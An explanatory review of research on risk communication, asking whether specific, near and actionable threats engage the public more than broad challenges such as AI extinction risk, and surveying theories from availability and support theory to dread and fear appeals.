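# Public attention to specific threats and to broad global challenges

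## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Risk communication means telling people about dangers to their health, safety or future, and often advising them what to do. Governments do it for floods and epidemics, scientists for climate change, and campaigners for dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone doing this has to decide how much to cover at once. A specific threat is one named danger with an identifiable cause and victims, such as a chatbot that harms a child. A broad challenge is a danger or theme that covers many causes and affects most of humanity, such as "global catastrophic risk" or "the future of AI".

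The usual advice favours specific threats, based on the claim that narrow, actionable topics draw more engagement than general themes about the future of the world. Versions of this claim appear in largely unrelated fields. *Using Digital Health to Enhance Risk Communication During Climate Events* criticises generic broadcast warnings and recommends tailored messages that tell individuals specifically how to stay safe, but adds that messages alone are not enough. *Earthquake preparedness and earthquake-related anxiety among emergency department patients* recommends moving from general risk awareness to feasible household actions. On AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) has not mobilised the public, and that talk of nearer harms,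 such as lost jobs, would work better.

The question matters most to organisations that work on broad subjects. Foresight organisations study long-range trends and risks to inform governments or the public. AI-risk organisations do research or campaign on dangers from AI, often including extinction. If the claim is right, these organisations should probably lead with something narrower than their main concern, though doing so would hide that concern for no gain if the claim is wrong. Some have already taken a side. The Centre for Future Generations co-wrote the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues and presents its argument on its own site in *From catastrophic to concrete*. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises supporters to start from shared values, speak plainly and personally, and avoid jumping straight to "existential risk".

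### Three features, and a fourth

The advice combines three features of a message that a writer can change separately.

- Scope is how much the topic covers, from a specific threat to a broad challenge.
- Psychological distance is how far away a risk feels. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, list its four dimensions: when the event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all.
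- Actionability is whether a message names something the audience can do and gives reason to think it will help.

These features can occur separately. A forecast that one Pacific island will lose its fresh water by 2090 is specific, but to a reader in Ohio it is distant and suggests nothing to do. A campaign can also attach a precise request to a very broad danger. In its guide *Talking to friends and the public*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, tells supporters to emphasise specific policy proposals. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) describes a similar approach at the AI company Anthropic, which warns of catastrophic harm in general, lists threats such as biological misuse and cyberattack, and then turns the list into requirements for testing and disclosure.

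A fourth feature, concreteness, is the degree to which a message names particular people, places, events and numbers. It is easy to confuse with scope. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues contrast "a nuclear weapon" with "North Korea's Hwasong-14 intercontinental ballistic missile". The concrete wording there is also narrower, but a writer can describe a broad challenge concretely too. The 1983 film *The Day After* had about as broad a subject as possible, nuclear war, and showed it through the inhabitants of a few towns in Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success in raising public concern. They explain this apparent exception to their thesis by psychological distance, since people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

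Concrete texts also tend to differ from abstract ones in other ways. According to *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages*, concrete descriptions ("conserving water", "recycling") concern how to do something, while abstract ones ("making the world a better place") concern why. So a writer who makes a text more concrete may unintentionally make it more actionable too. The link between concreteness and distance seems weaker. Wang and colleagues found distance and abstraction unrelated in three studies of climate change, although a well-known theory holds that people think of distant things more abstractly.

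Changing any of these features counts as framing, which means presenting the same issue through different aspects, examples or wording. A standard example is the choice to call a programme "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" in a poll.

### One risk in four versions

The table describes four versions of one AI risk, an attack on essential services. The first is the baseline, and each of the others differs from it in one feature.

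| Version | Text | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Within fifty years, attackers could use AI to disable the services that societies depend on. | None |
| Specific | Within fifty years, attackers could use AI to disable hospital computers. | Scope |
| Near | Within twelve months, attackers could use AI to disable the services that societies depend on. | Psychological distance |
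| Actionable | The baseline text, followed by: Ask your representative to require safety tests of new AI models, so that developers can fix dangerous abilities before release. | Actionability |

A writer could also make the baseline more concrete while keeping it broad and distant: "In June 2076 Rosa Martin, a bus driver in Lyon, wakes to find no power, no water and no money in her account, and people in four thousand other cities wake to the same."

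If researchers show each version to a separate group of people, chosen at random, the difference between the Specific and Baseline groups estimates the effect of narrowing the topic, and the difference between the Near and Baseline groups estimates the effect of the earlier date. A real campaign might instead send a message like this: "Last month an AI-written attack closed the emergency room at St Anne's, where your neighbours go. Call your senator tonight about the hospital security bill." This message differs from the baseline in scope, distance, concreteness and actionability, so if it brings in twice as many responses, researchers can't tell which change caused the increase. The request to call may account for the whole increase, in which case an organisation could keep its broad subject and add a request. Brutger and colleagues make the same point about experiments in political science,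 where a researcher who changes several dimensions of abstraction at once learns little about which one drove the result.

Changing even one phrase can affect readers' beliefs in unintended ways. A reader of the Near version may conclude that AI is already very capable, or that an attack is more likely, not just sooner. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a foreign country "a democracy" in a scenario also changed what readers believed about its location. Asking readers to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating the background facts helped, but only for those facts and others closely tied to them. Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking for this problem by asking each group about background matters on which the groups ought to agree. The problem is serious for a psychologist who wants to isolate the effect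 of distance, but less serious for a campaigner who only has to choose between two phrases, since the experiment compares exactly those phrases.

Length also complicates the comparison, because the Actionable version is longer than the others. Brutger and colleagues found that added contextual detail weakened the effects of their experimental messages because respondents recalled the key information less well. A careful test would lengthen the shorter versions with a neutral sentence.

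### Five outcomes

Drawing more engagement is only one goal a communicator might have. In interviews for *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, 22 officials named education as a goal, 13 named influencing action and 9 named managing emotions. Many named several goals. Studies of messages measure five main outcomes.

Engagement is observable attention, such as clicks, reading time, shares and searches. It does not imply agreement. *Emotion and Engagement in Reddit Climate Talk* examined 533,699 Reddit posts and comments on climate change and found that topics about solutions dominated the discussion and also produced a good deal of dispute.

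Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster names the risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything people care about. Researchers usually measure salience without naming the issue, or by making people choose between issues. Concern can be high while salience is low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from before late 2025 in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

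Policy support is agreement with a particular law, rule or item of spending. Action is what people do, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator, donating, voting or storing water. Many studies record only what people intend to do, which is easier to measure. *The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism*, a randomised trial, measured only intentions and warns that models linking intention to behaviour often predict poorly.

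A hypothetical case shows how the outcomes can diverge. A group sends 10,000 people a message about chatbots that harm children, sends a different 10,000 a message about human extinction from AI, and then surveys everyone.

| Outcome | Children message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement: people who open it | 600 | 300 |
| Concern: "very worried" about AI | 45% | 40% |
| Salience: name AI, unprompted, as the top problem | 4% | 6% |
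| Policy support: age limits on chatbots | 80% | 70% |
| Policy support: limits on the most powerful AI systems | 55% | 65% |
| Action: people who write to a legislator | 12 | 30 |

The children message gets 600 readers, and 2% of them (12 people) write a letter. The extinction message gets 300 readers, and 10% of them (30 people) write one. A researcher would therefore recommend the children message if they counted clicks, but the extinction message if they counted letters. Which message does better on policy support depends on which law the survey asks about, and that matters a lot to a group that wants only one of the two laws.

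### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different messages, or to no message, and compare the groups. Because chance formed the groups, a difference too large to be luck comes from the message. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists, explains that this is better than asking people how information affects their support for a policy, because they may answer inaccurately or untruthfully. The weakness of these experiments is their setting, since researchers often pay participants to read texts they would scroll past at home, and many measure the outcome a few minutes later.

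A preference test shows each person several messages and asks which is the most compelling and which the least. Forcing a choice stops respondents from rating everything highly and produces a clear ranking. But people may judge poorly what would move them, so EGAP's worry about direct questions applies here too. The ranking also only compares the messages with each other. A message that comes last may still raise concern compared with no message, but the test can't show this because it has no group that saw nothing.

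Field data are records of what people did in ordinary life, such as which articles they read or shared. The behaviour is real, but the texts differ in too many ways. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) give the example of product reviews, which vary in sentiment, product category, specificity, writing quality and author style. To find the effect of specificity, an analyst needs specific and general texts that are otherwise alike, and may match them using software that summarises each text. If the summaries also capture the specific wording, every specific text looks unlike every general one and no matches can be made. Neubrander and colleagues propose hiding the words that define the feature before the software learns to summarise the texts. This works best where the analyst can list those words, as with "loved" and "hated" in a review. Listing the words that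 make a risk feel near would be much harder. Publishers avoid part of the problem when they show readers different headlines for the same article at random.

Polls record what a sample of people say at one date. A series of polls can show that worry rose, but seldom which message or event raised it, and the answers depend on whether the pollster names the risk first. Case records, meaning the histories of particular campaigns and organisations, can show that something is possible, for instance that a very broad warning once reached a head of government, but not what would have happened with a narrower one.

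### Reading an effect size

Researchers measure worry or support on scales of different lengths, so they often convert their results into standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The group that saw no message averages 50, and the group that read a warning averages 54. The effect size is (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of those who read the warning are more worried than the average person who did not. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small shift across a whole electorate can still matter.

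The first study to report an effect can greatly overestimate it. An early experiment on whether people think more abstractly about distant events found an effect of 0.92. When Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with 2,941 people, they found an effect of 0.08 (*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*). On the worry scale above, the first effect would be 18 points and the second less than two.

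Effect sizes also let researchers compare outcomes within one study. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared people who wrote stories about their own lives under a future risk with people who read an expert's story. Writing made two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but policy attitudes moved by 0.16 for one risk and 0.54 for the other.

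## Theories of why narrow threats weigh more, and the payment experiments behind them

Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why a specific threat might move people more than a broad challenge. Most of these theories originally explained how people judge probabilities, set prices or decide what to give, and campaigners borrowed them later. Other researchers have repeated some of the best-known studies with larger samples and not found the same results.

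### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since people recall common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

In their best-known demonstration, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. It is much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in the middle. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

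Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an event that has never happened is by how easily they can imagine a story leading to it from the present. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or nearly so. They also thought that people consider only simple stories, in which few things change at once. If so, a warning about "global catastrophic risk" is at a disadvantage, because the phrase suggests no particular story, while "attackers shut down a hospital's computers" is one. Experience may also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that people on flood plains worried about.

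The theory is about ease of imagining, though, and a broad catastrophe can be easy to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a film in which an accident starts a thermonuclear war. They expected many readers to have noticed that such a film made the event seem more likely. They relied on common experience and ran no experiment on this, but it fits the idea that a single vivid story can help a very broad warning. They also suspected that a compelling story makes other stories harder to think of. If an organisation worries about many dangers from AI, a successful campaign about one of them might therefore make the others harder for people to think of.

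Textbooks often illustrate availability with press coverage of death. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes, and concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, which newspapers also cover too heavily. Pachur reanalysed their data in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), together with data from repetitions of the study in Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries. People's estimates were distorted in the same way only in the original American data, and the three datasets combined gave evidence against such a distortion. Further analysis suggested that people relied more on deaths among people they knew than on deaths in the news.

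These samples were small, between 45 and 85 people, and Pachur compared rank orders, which can hide finer distortions. Even so, heavy coverage of a threat may affect people's sense of how common it is less than the textbooks suggest.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a more exact account in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description A has some support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that the person has in mind. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

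P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A second assumption concerns what happens when someone "unpacks" a general description H into parts, H1 and H2, that together cover the same ground:

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

Naming an event's parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make known ones more prominent, so support can rise even though the event has not changed.

Suppose a pollster asks whether a new technology will cause a disaster that kills a million people this century. For one respondent, "disaster" has a support of 2 and "no disaster" a support of 8, so the judged probability of a disaster is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. The pollster then rewords the question to mention that the first such disaster could come from an engineered virus, a failure of power grids or an AI system that escapes control. Suppose these are the only possible causes. Support for "disaster" rises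 to 3, and the judged probability rises to 3 / (3 + 8), or about 27%.

Finally, the pollster asks about each cause alone. The virus has support of 1.5 against 8.5 for everything else, which gives 15%. The other two causes each have support of 1 against 9, which gives 10%. The three answers add up to 35%, although the respondent put the whole at 20%.

In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 students and staff at Stanford University that a student majored in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course. Participants then judged the probability of each major separately. The four answers should add up to 100%, but they added up to more for all but seven participants.

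The total was also higher when the course suited all four majors, as statistics does, than when it suited none of them well, as with French literature. Evidence that fits every possibility can apparently make them all seem likelier. A report that AI systems are becoming more capable might likewise make many specific AI threats seem likelier at once.

In the same experiment, a separate group rated how closely each course related to "the social sciences as a whole". Their ratings were closer to the rating for the best-matching subject than to the average of the four. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people thought of the subject that fitted best. Similarly, someone who hears "dangers from AI" may think of the AI danger they find most plausible, in which case the broad label would lose little weight compared with naming that danger.

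Unpacking a threat into a list of examples can also make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, told students about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "horses or some other types of pets", which covers the same cases. Across a set of such questions, the average estimate fell from 56.2% to 44.6% when the wording included an unlikely example. Likely examples, such as tarantulas, left it almost unchanged at 57.3%. The study used only a handful of questions, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues had seen the same reversal before, when people judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause". A campaigner who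 adds a far-fetched route to catastrophe to a list of plausible ones could therefore make the catastrophe seem less likely.

Dividing a risk into smaller probabilities can also make it seem less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. One group also read a list of seven kinds of flea that could carry it. Another group read the same list with a separate probability for each flea, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. The second group judged infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor think that each small number prompts thoughts about why the event may not happen, and that people average these thoughts when they should add them. The effect could matter for organisations that publish a small probability for each of many global risks.

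Support theory does not predict that one part will seem more likely than the whole. In the worked example, the virus is judged 15% likely and the disaster 20%. The theory is a reason for a broad warning to name several plausible threats instead of only the category, but not a reason to name just one.

### Construal level theory

According to construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman present in *Temporal Construal*, people represent distant events by a few general features and near events by concrete details. A researcher might think of a study planned for next year as "advancing science" and of the same study this afternoon as typing in data. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) applies the idea to all four dimensions of distance. The proposed cause is a habit that forms because people usually learn details only as an event approaches. They come to associate distance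 with generality, and continue to do so even when they have the same information about near and distant events.

Trope and Liberman argue that distance shifts weight from the details of an event to its general meaning. Giving a dollar to a homeless person in the subway late at night may feel unappealing today, but it looks better when imagined a year ahead, because people then think of it as "helping another person". Cheating in an exam should look worse from a distance, because people think of it as "cheating" rather than as a quick look at a neighbour's paper. By this reasoning, a danger whose general meaning is terrible, such as the end of humanity, might seem worse from far away, although communicators often take the theory to mean that people care less about distant dangers.

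Time discounting is a simpler explanation for why near threats weigh more, because people usually give less weight to later outcomes. But in the research that Trope and Liberman review, people discounted losses less than gains, and large sums less than small ones. Waiting for something bad can also be unpleasant. Most of this research used amounts of money and delays within a lifetime, so it provides little direct evidence about catastrophes decades away. Still, the pattern suggests that people discount a very large loss less than a small one.

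The link between distance and abstraction, on which construal level theory rests, now looks very weak. Calderon and colleagues, whose replication found only a tiny effect of distance in time, also tested the other three kinds of distance, with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions altogether. Participants imagined everyday activities as near or distant, then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. The effect of distance in space was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 in the original study, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

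Other checks confirmed that people perceived the differences in distance, so a weak manipulation does not explain the result well. The study's main weakness is that it used only one measure of abstraction. It also did not test whether distance affects concern or behaviour, so closeness might still help for some other reason. To find out, researchers have tried to make global risks feel close.

### Paying for a part and for the whole

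Willingness-to-pay studies compare narrow and broad risks by asking people how much they would pay. Each person usually sees only one version, as in ordinary life, where people rarely see a narrow and a broad appeal side by side.

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. The purchases were hypothetical. The policies covered different causes of death:

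| Policy covers death from | Average price offered |
|---|---|
| Any act of terrorism | $14.12 |
| Any reason | $12.03 |
| Mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism | $10.31 |

People offered more for the terrorism policy than for one that covered terrorism and everything else. They offered a total of $24.43 for the two narrow policies, about twice what they offered for the complete one. Writers who recommend specific threats often cite this result, but narrowness alone does not explain it, because people offered less for the mechanical failure policy in the third row, which is also narrow, than for the one covering "any reason". Something about terrorism must have raised the offers, perhaps its vividness only a few years after the bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, or the fear that deliberate killing arouses. People also have to imagine much of the risk. According to *Sacrificing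 Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, there is little hard evidence about the likelihood of terrorism, and people's estimates vary widely.

Johnson and colleagues also compared two policies with almost the same scope. People offered an average of $47.12 for insurance against hospital stays due to "any disease or accident", and $41.53 for stays due to "any reason". The first policy covers no more than the second, but it names what "any reason" might mean. This fits support theory well, and suggests that people can value insurance against a broad risk more when a few concrete words describe the risk, even if those words don't narrow it.

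Some people also seem to round the small probability of a catastrophe down to zero, and the size of the loss then makes no difference to them. When Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses in a laboratory, many bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss.

For *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch telephoned residents of the Vancouver area and asked what they would pay for one of three nested improvements. One group priced a wide range of environmental services, including preparation for disasters. A second group priced only the disaster preparation, and a third only the rescue equipment and trained staff within it. The median answers were $50, $50 and $25.

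Kahneman and Knetsch then asked the first two groups how much of their money should go to the smaller items. The median for rescue equipment was $25 among people who had considered it alone, $16 among those who had started with disaster preparation, and $1 among those who had started with environmental services. Researchers call this effect embedding, meaning that people value a thing differently depending on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. Kahneman and Knetsch argued that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing, and that a small good cause provides nearly as much of it as a large one. The economist V. Kerry Smith objected that their questions were too vague to support such a general conclusion.

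Embedding is a weaker argument for narrow topics than it may seem. In Vancouver the broadest cause attracted as much money as disaster preparation and twice as much as rescue equipment. Its breadth brought in little extra money but did not put people off. Embedding gives a reason for a narrow appeal to a group that works only on rescue equipment and fears that the money will go elsewhere, but not to a group that works on the whole range.

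Scope neglect means that people respond too little to the size of a problem. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil-contaminated ponds. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research, and such results helped the case against using surveys to set damages.

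Critics noted that the questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so all three losses may have sounded small. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson reported that most studies comparing separate groups found higher payments for larger benefits. Even if the bird study is fully accepted, it shows only that larger numbers add little. A warning about eight billion deaths might be barely more effective than one about eight thousand, but the study gives no reason to expect it to be less effective.

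### One victim, many victims and those out of reach

Charities often present a single person in place of a large problem. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested how this affects donations in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others gave statistics about hunger in Africa. In one of the experiments, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics, and $1.43 after reading both.

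In the third group, the statistics seemed to cancel most of the benefit of Rokia's story, which is a problem for anyone hoping to combine a personal story with the wider picture. Small and colleagues thought that the story worked through feeling, and that figures put people in a more calculating frame of mind.

A larger study did not find the effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, by Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023), repeated two of the original experiments with 1,004 people. Whether the victim was identified explained essentially none of the variation in donations, compared with 5% in the original. The donations were hypothetical, unlike those in the original, which matters because people can be generous to everyone when it costs them nothing. But an earlier review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016), which combined many experiments,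 also found only a very small average effect, a correlation of 0.05, and Maier and colleagues saw signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect is probably small at best, and it concerns people who are already suffering, whereas the victims of a future catastrophe cannot yet be identified.

Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga (2015) studied a different obstacle in *Pseudoinefficacy*. They asked people how good they would feel about helping a child in need. People expected to feel less good when the appeal also showed children their donation could not help. The researchers consider this irrational, because the donation helps the child just as much either way. They called it pseudo-inefficacy, a false sense that one's help is ineffective.

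An earlier experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found a similar effect for lives saved. People valued a programme to save 4,500 refugees more if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. Both findings suggest that a broad challenge can make any single contribution seem negligible. They also suggest that a message could keep its broad subject and avoid this effect by describing an action that deals with most of the problem. A policy that would prevent extinction would in a sense solve the whole problem, whereas a donation that feeds one child among millions would not. No study in this group tested that comparison.

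### Competition for attention

Other theories start from the limited attention a society can give to its problems. Anthony Downs described a typical pattern, the issue-attention cycle, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts know about a problem but the public does not. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They lose interest as they become discouraged or bored, or as another problem arrives. The issue then stays in the background and occasionally regains attention, though laws and agencies created during the period of enthusiasm often survive.

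Downs thought that problems were especially likely to fade from public attention if they hurt only a minority, if solving them threatened arrangements that benefit many people, and if they were not exciting in themselves. The first condition suggests that narrow topics should fade sooner. Downs expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues partly because pollution threatened almost everyone, so politicians could act without turning a majority against them. He also thought it helped that the word "environment" was vague enough to cover many causes. He based his argument on his reading of recent American politics and did not formally test it.

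In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk criticised the idea that social problems pass through a fixed sequence of stages. They described problems as competing in public arenas, such as newspapers, legislative committees, courts and charitable foundations. Every arena has limited capacity, because a newspaper has only so many columns, a committee only so many days of hearings, and ordinary people only so much sympathy left after their own troubles. Drama, novelty and a fit with powerful interests help a problem win a place, while repetition bores the audience.

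Under this model, an unchanging warning about the future of the world can't easily stay on the agenda. A broad subject can still remain there if it supplies a series of new, specific events. Discussion of AI, for example, might move from a cyberattack to a lawsuit to a laboratory's decision to delay a model, with the same underlying concern each time.

The psychologist Elke Weber, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, proposed a similar limit in individuals. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about other dangers. If that is right, people would worry less about a distant global risk whenever something more urgent appeared.

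The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test this. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found that their views on the reality and seriousness of climate change hardly changed. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) examined surveys, news and social media data. They found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, but people who worried more about COVID-19 did not worry less about the climate.

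Attention seems to be limited in a way that worry is not, at least over months. A crisis can reduce news coverage of a global risk, and probably make people think about it less, without making them less worried about it.

### Dread

The theories so far mostly explain why people choose smaller or closer topics, but research on risk perception gives the main theoretical reason to expect a very large danger to hold people's attention. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised a decade of studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on a range of qualities. The ratings fell into two main groups. One, which Slovic called dread risk, combined a feeling of dread with lack of control, fatal consequences, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and the potential to kill many people at once. The other, unknown risk, covered hazards that are new,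 hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their harm.

Dread was the better predictor of public opinion. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Nuclear power is the standard example. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies because of what might happen in a single disaster. Experts, whose judgments followed expected yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

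AI that escapes human control would presumably score high on both groups of qualities, since it is new, uncontrollable by definition and could kill everyone. If dread works as Slovic described, the size of the danger helps it draw attention, and focusing on a smaller harm than extinction would lose that advantage. Christine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber (2016) repeated an early study with a new sample and found much the same structure of qualities, so that structure has held up better than the effects of distance or of identified victims.

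Applying it to messages is difficult for two reasons. The studies compare hazards that differ in many respects, so they cannot show that adding the word "catastrophe" to a warning would raise concern. Nuclear power is also a named technology with recognisable buildings and a famous accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its dread came from a broad potential for harm attached to a definite source, whereas "global catastrophic risk" has the same potential but no source to picture. Weber argued in 2006 that global warming failed to frighten people for a related reason, because most had no personal experience that would make them feel the danger.

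### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers one reason why dread might backfire. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon began to develop it in the 1980s from the work of anthropologist Ernest Becker. Humans know they will die, and the three proposed that people control the resulting fear by holding on to a cultural worldview that gives life lasting meaning, and to a sense of their own worth within it. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend their worldview and reject those who challenge it.

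In an early experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked municipal court judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The theory's supporters later reported hundreds of similar results. A warning about human extinction is a strong reminder of death, and it also raises the prospect of losing the culture that was supposed to outlast the individual. By this account, readers might push the warning away or turn against the people who deliver it.

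*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated a well-known test of terror management theory and did not reproduce the basic finding. In the experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. According to the theory, thinking about death should strengthen their preference for the writer who praised the country. Across 21 laboratories and about 2,200 people, the effect was close to zero, and it made no clear difference whether the original researchers had advised on the procedure.

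Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that when these were excluded, an effect appeared in the laboratories that had followed expert advice. Such an effect would depend on using only a small part of the data. Terror management theory is now a poor basis for predicting that people will recoil from talk of extinction, though they may still do so for simpler reasons, such as feeling helpless.

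### Predictions for each feature

These theories don't predict that people will generally give narrow threats more weight. Availability favours a specific threat only if it is easier to picture than the broad one. A narrow risk can also carry less weight, as when people valued flight insurance against mechanical failure less than cover for all causes. Embedding and scope neglect imply that people give a broader threat little extra weight, not that they give it less. Dread favours the larger danger. Availability and dread can therefore conflict, as they do in a choice between one child harmed by a chatbot and the death of everyone, and none of these theories predicts which will have the stronger effect.

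The prediction for closeness is clearer in one respect, because people discount later outcomes and often prepare for what they have already experienced. Construal level theory adds little, since its central effect is tiny and even its original form allows distant dangers to gain weight from their general meaning. Closeness in time may also work quite differently from closeness to people one knows. Pachur's results suggest that people judge risks partly from the experience of friends and relatives, but an organisation cannot change whom its audience knows.

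Concreteness has the most consistent theoretical support. A definite story is easier to imagine, and naming plausible causes can raise both the judged probability of a risk and the price people will pay to insure against it. This applies to broad challenges as well as specific threats. The story of the bus driver in Lyon, for example, is concrete but doesn't limit the danger to one city. The effect fails with the wrong details, such as an implausible example or a column of small probabilities.

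These theories barely address actionability. Pseudo-inefficacy suggests that people want their help to feel complete, and Downs thought that interest falls once the cost of a solution becomes clear. Neither explains what happens when a frightening message includes an instruction that people can follow. Most of the experiments also measure only probability estimates, feelings or willingness to pay, and a person's willingness to pay $14.12 for terrorism insurance doesn't show whether they would write to anyone about airport security.

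## Warnings that tell people what to do

Health researchers have studied fear appeals, messages that stress the harm that will come to people who ignore their advice, since the 1950s. Many of their experiments varied both how frightening the message was and what instructions it gave. The researchers also measure efficacy, which has two parts. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the recommended action, and response efficacy is the belief that the action works.

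### Tetanus at Yale

In the 1960s Yale University's health centre offered students free tetanus injections. Leventhal, Singer and Jones tested what would persuade final-year students to get one (*Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, 1965). Some students read a booklet with dramatic descriptions of the disease, and others read a dispassionate one. According to a retelling by Anecdote, a business-storytelling company, both booklets contained the same information about the vaccination. Some students also received a plan for getting the injection, with a campus map that marked the health centre, the hours when they could go, and a request to find a time in their week.

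The frightening booklet improved students' attitudes to the injection and strengthened their intention to get it, but did not change how many got it. The plan raised that number, with about 28% of the students who received it getting the injection, compared with 3% of those who read only a general recommendation. Final-year students presumably knew where the health centre was, so the map probably taught them little. It seems more likely that the plan made them settle on a time. The difference cannot be due to scope, because all the students read about the same specific threat.

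Some alarm was still necessary, because students who received the plan without a booklet did not act on it. The study was also small. Only 59 of the students who read a booklet had not already been vaccinated, so the two percentages represent about eight people and one person.

### Two responses to the same fear

Leventhal then proposed that a frightening message sets off two separate efforts, one to control the danger and one to control the fear. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte developed this idea into the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as one of the most widely applied theories in the field. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that a reader first assesses the threat and then efficacy. The full sequence has three steps.

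1. The reader judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
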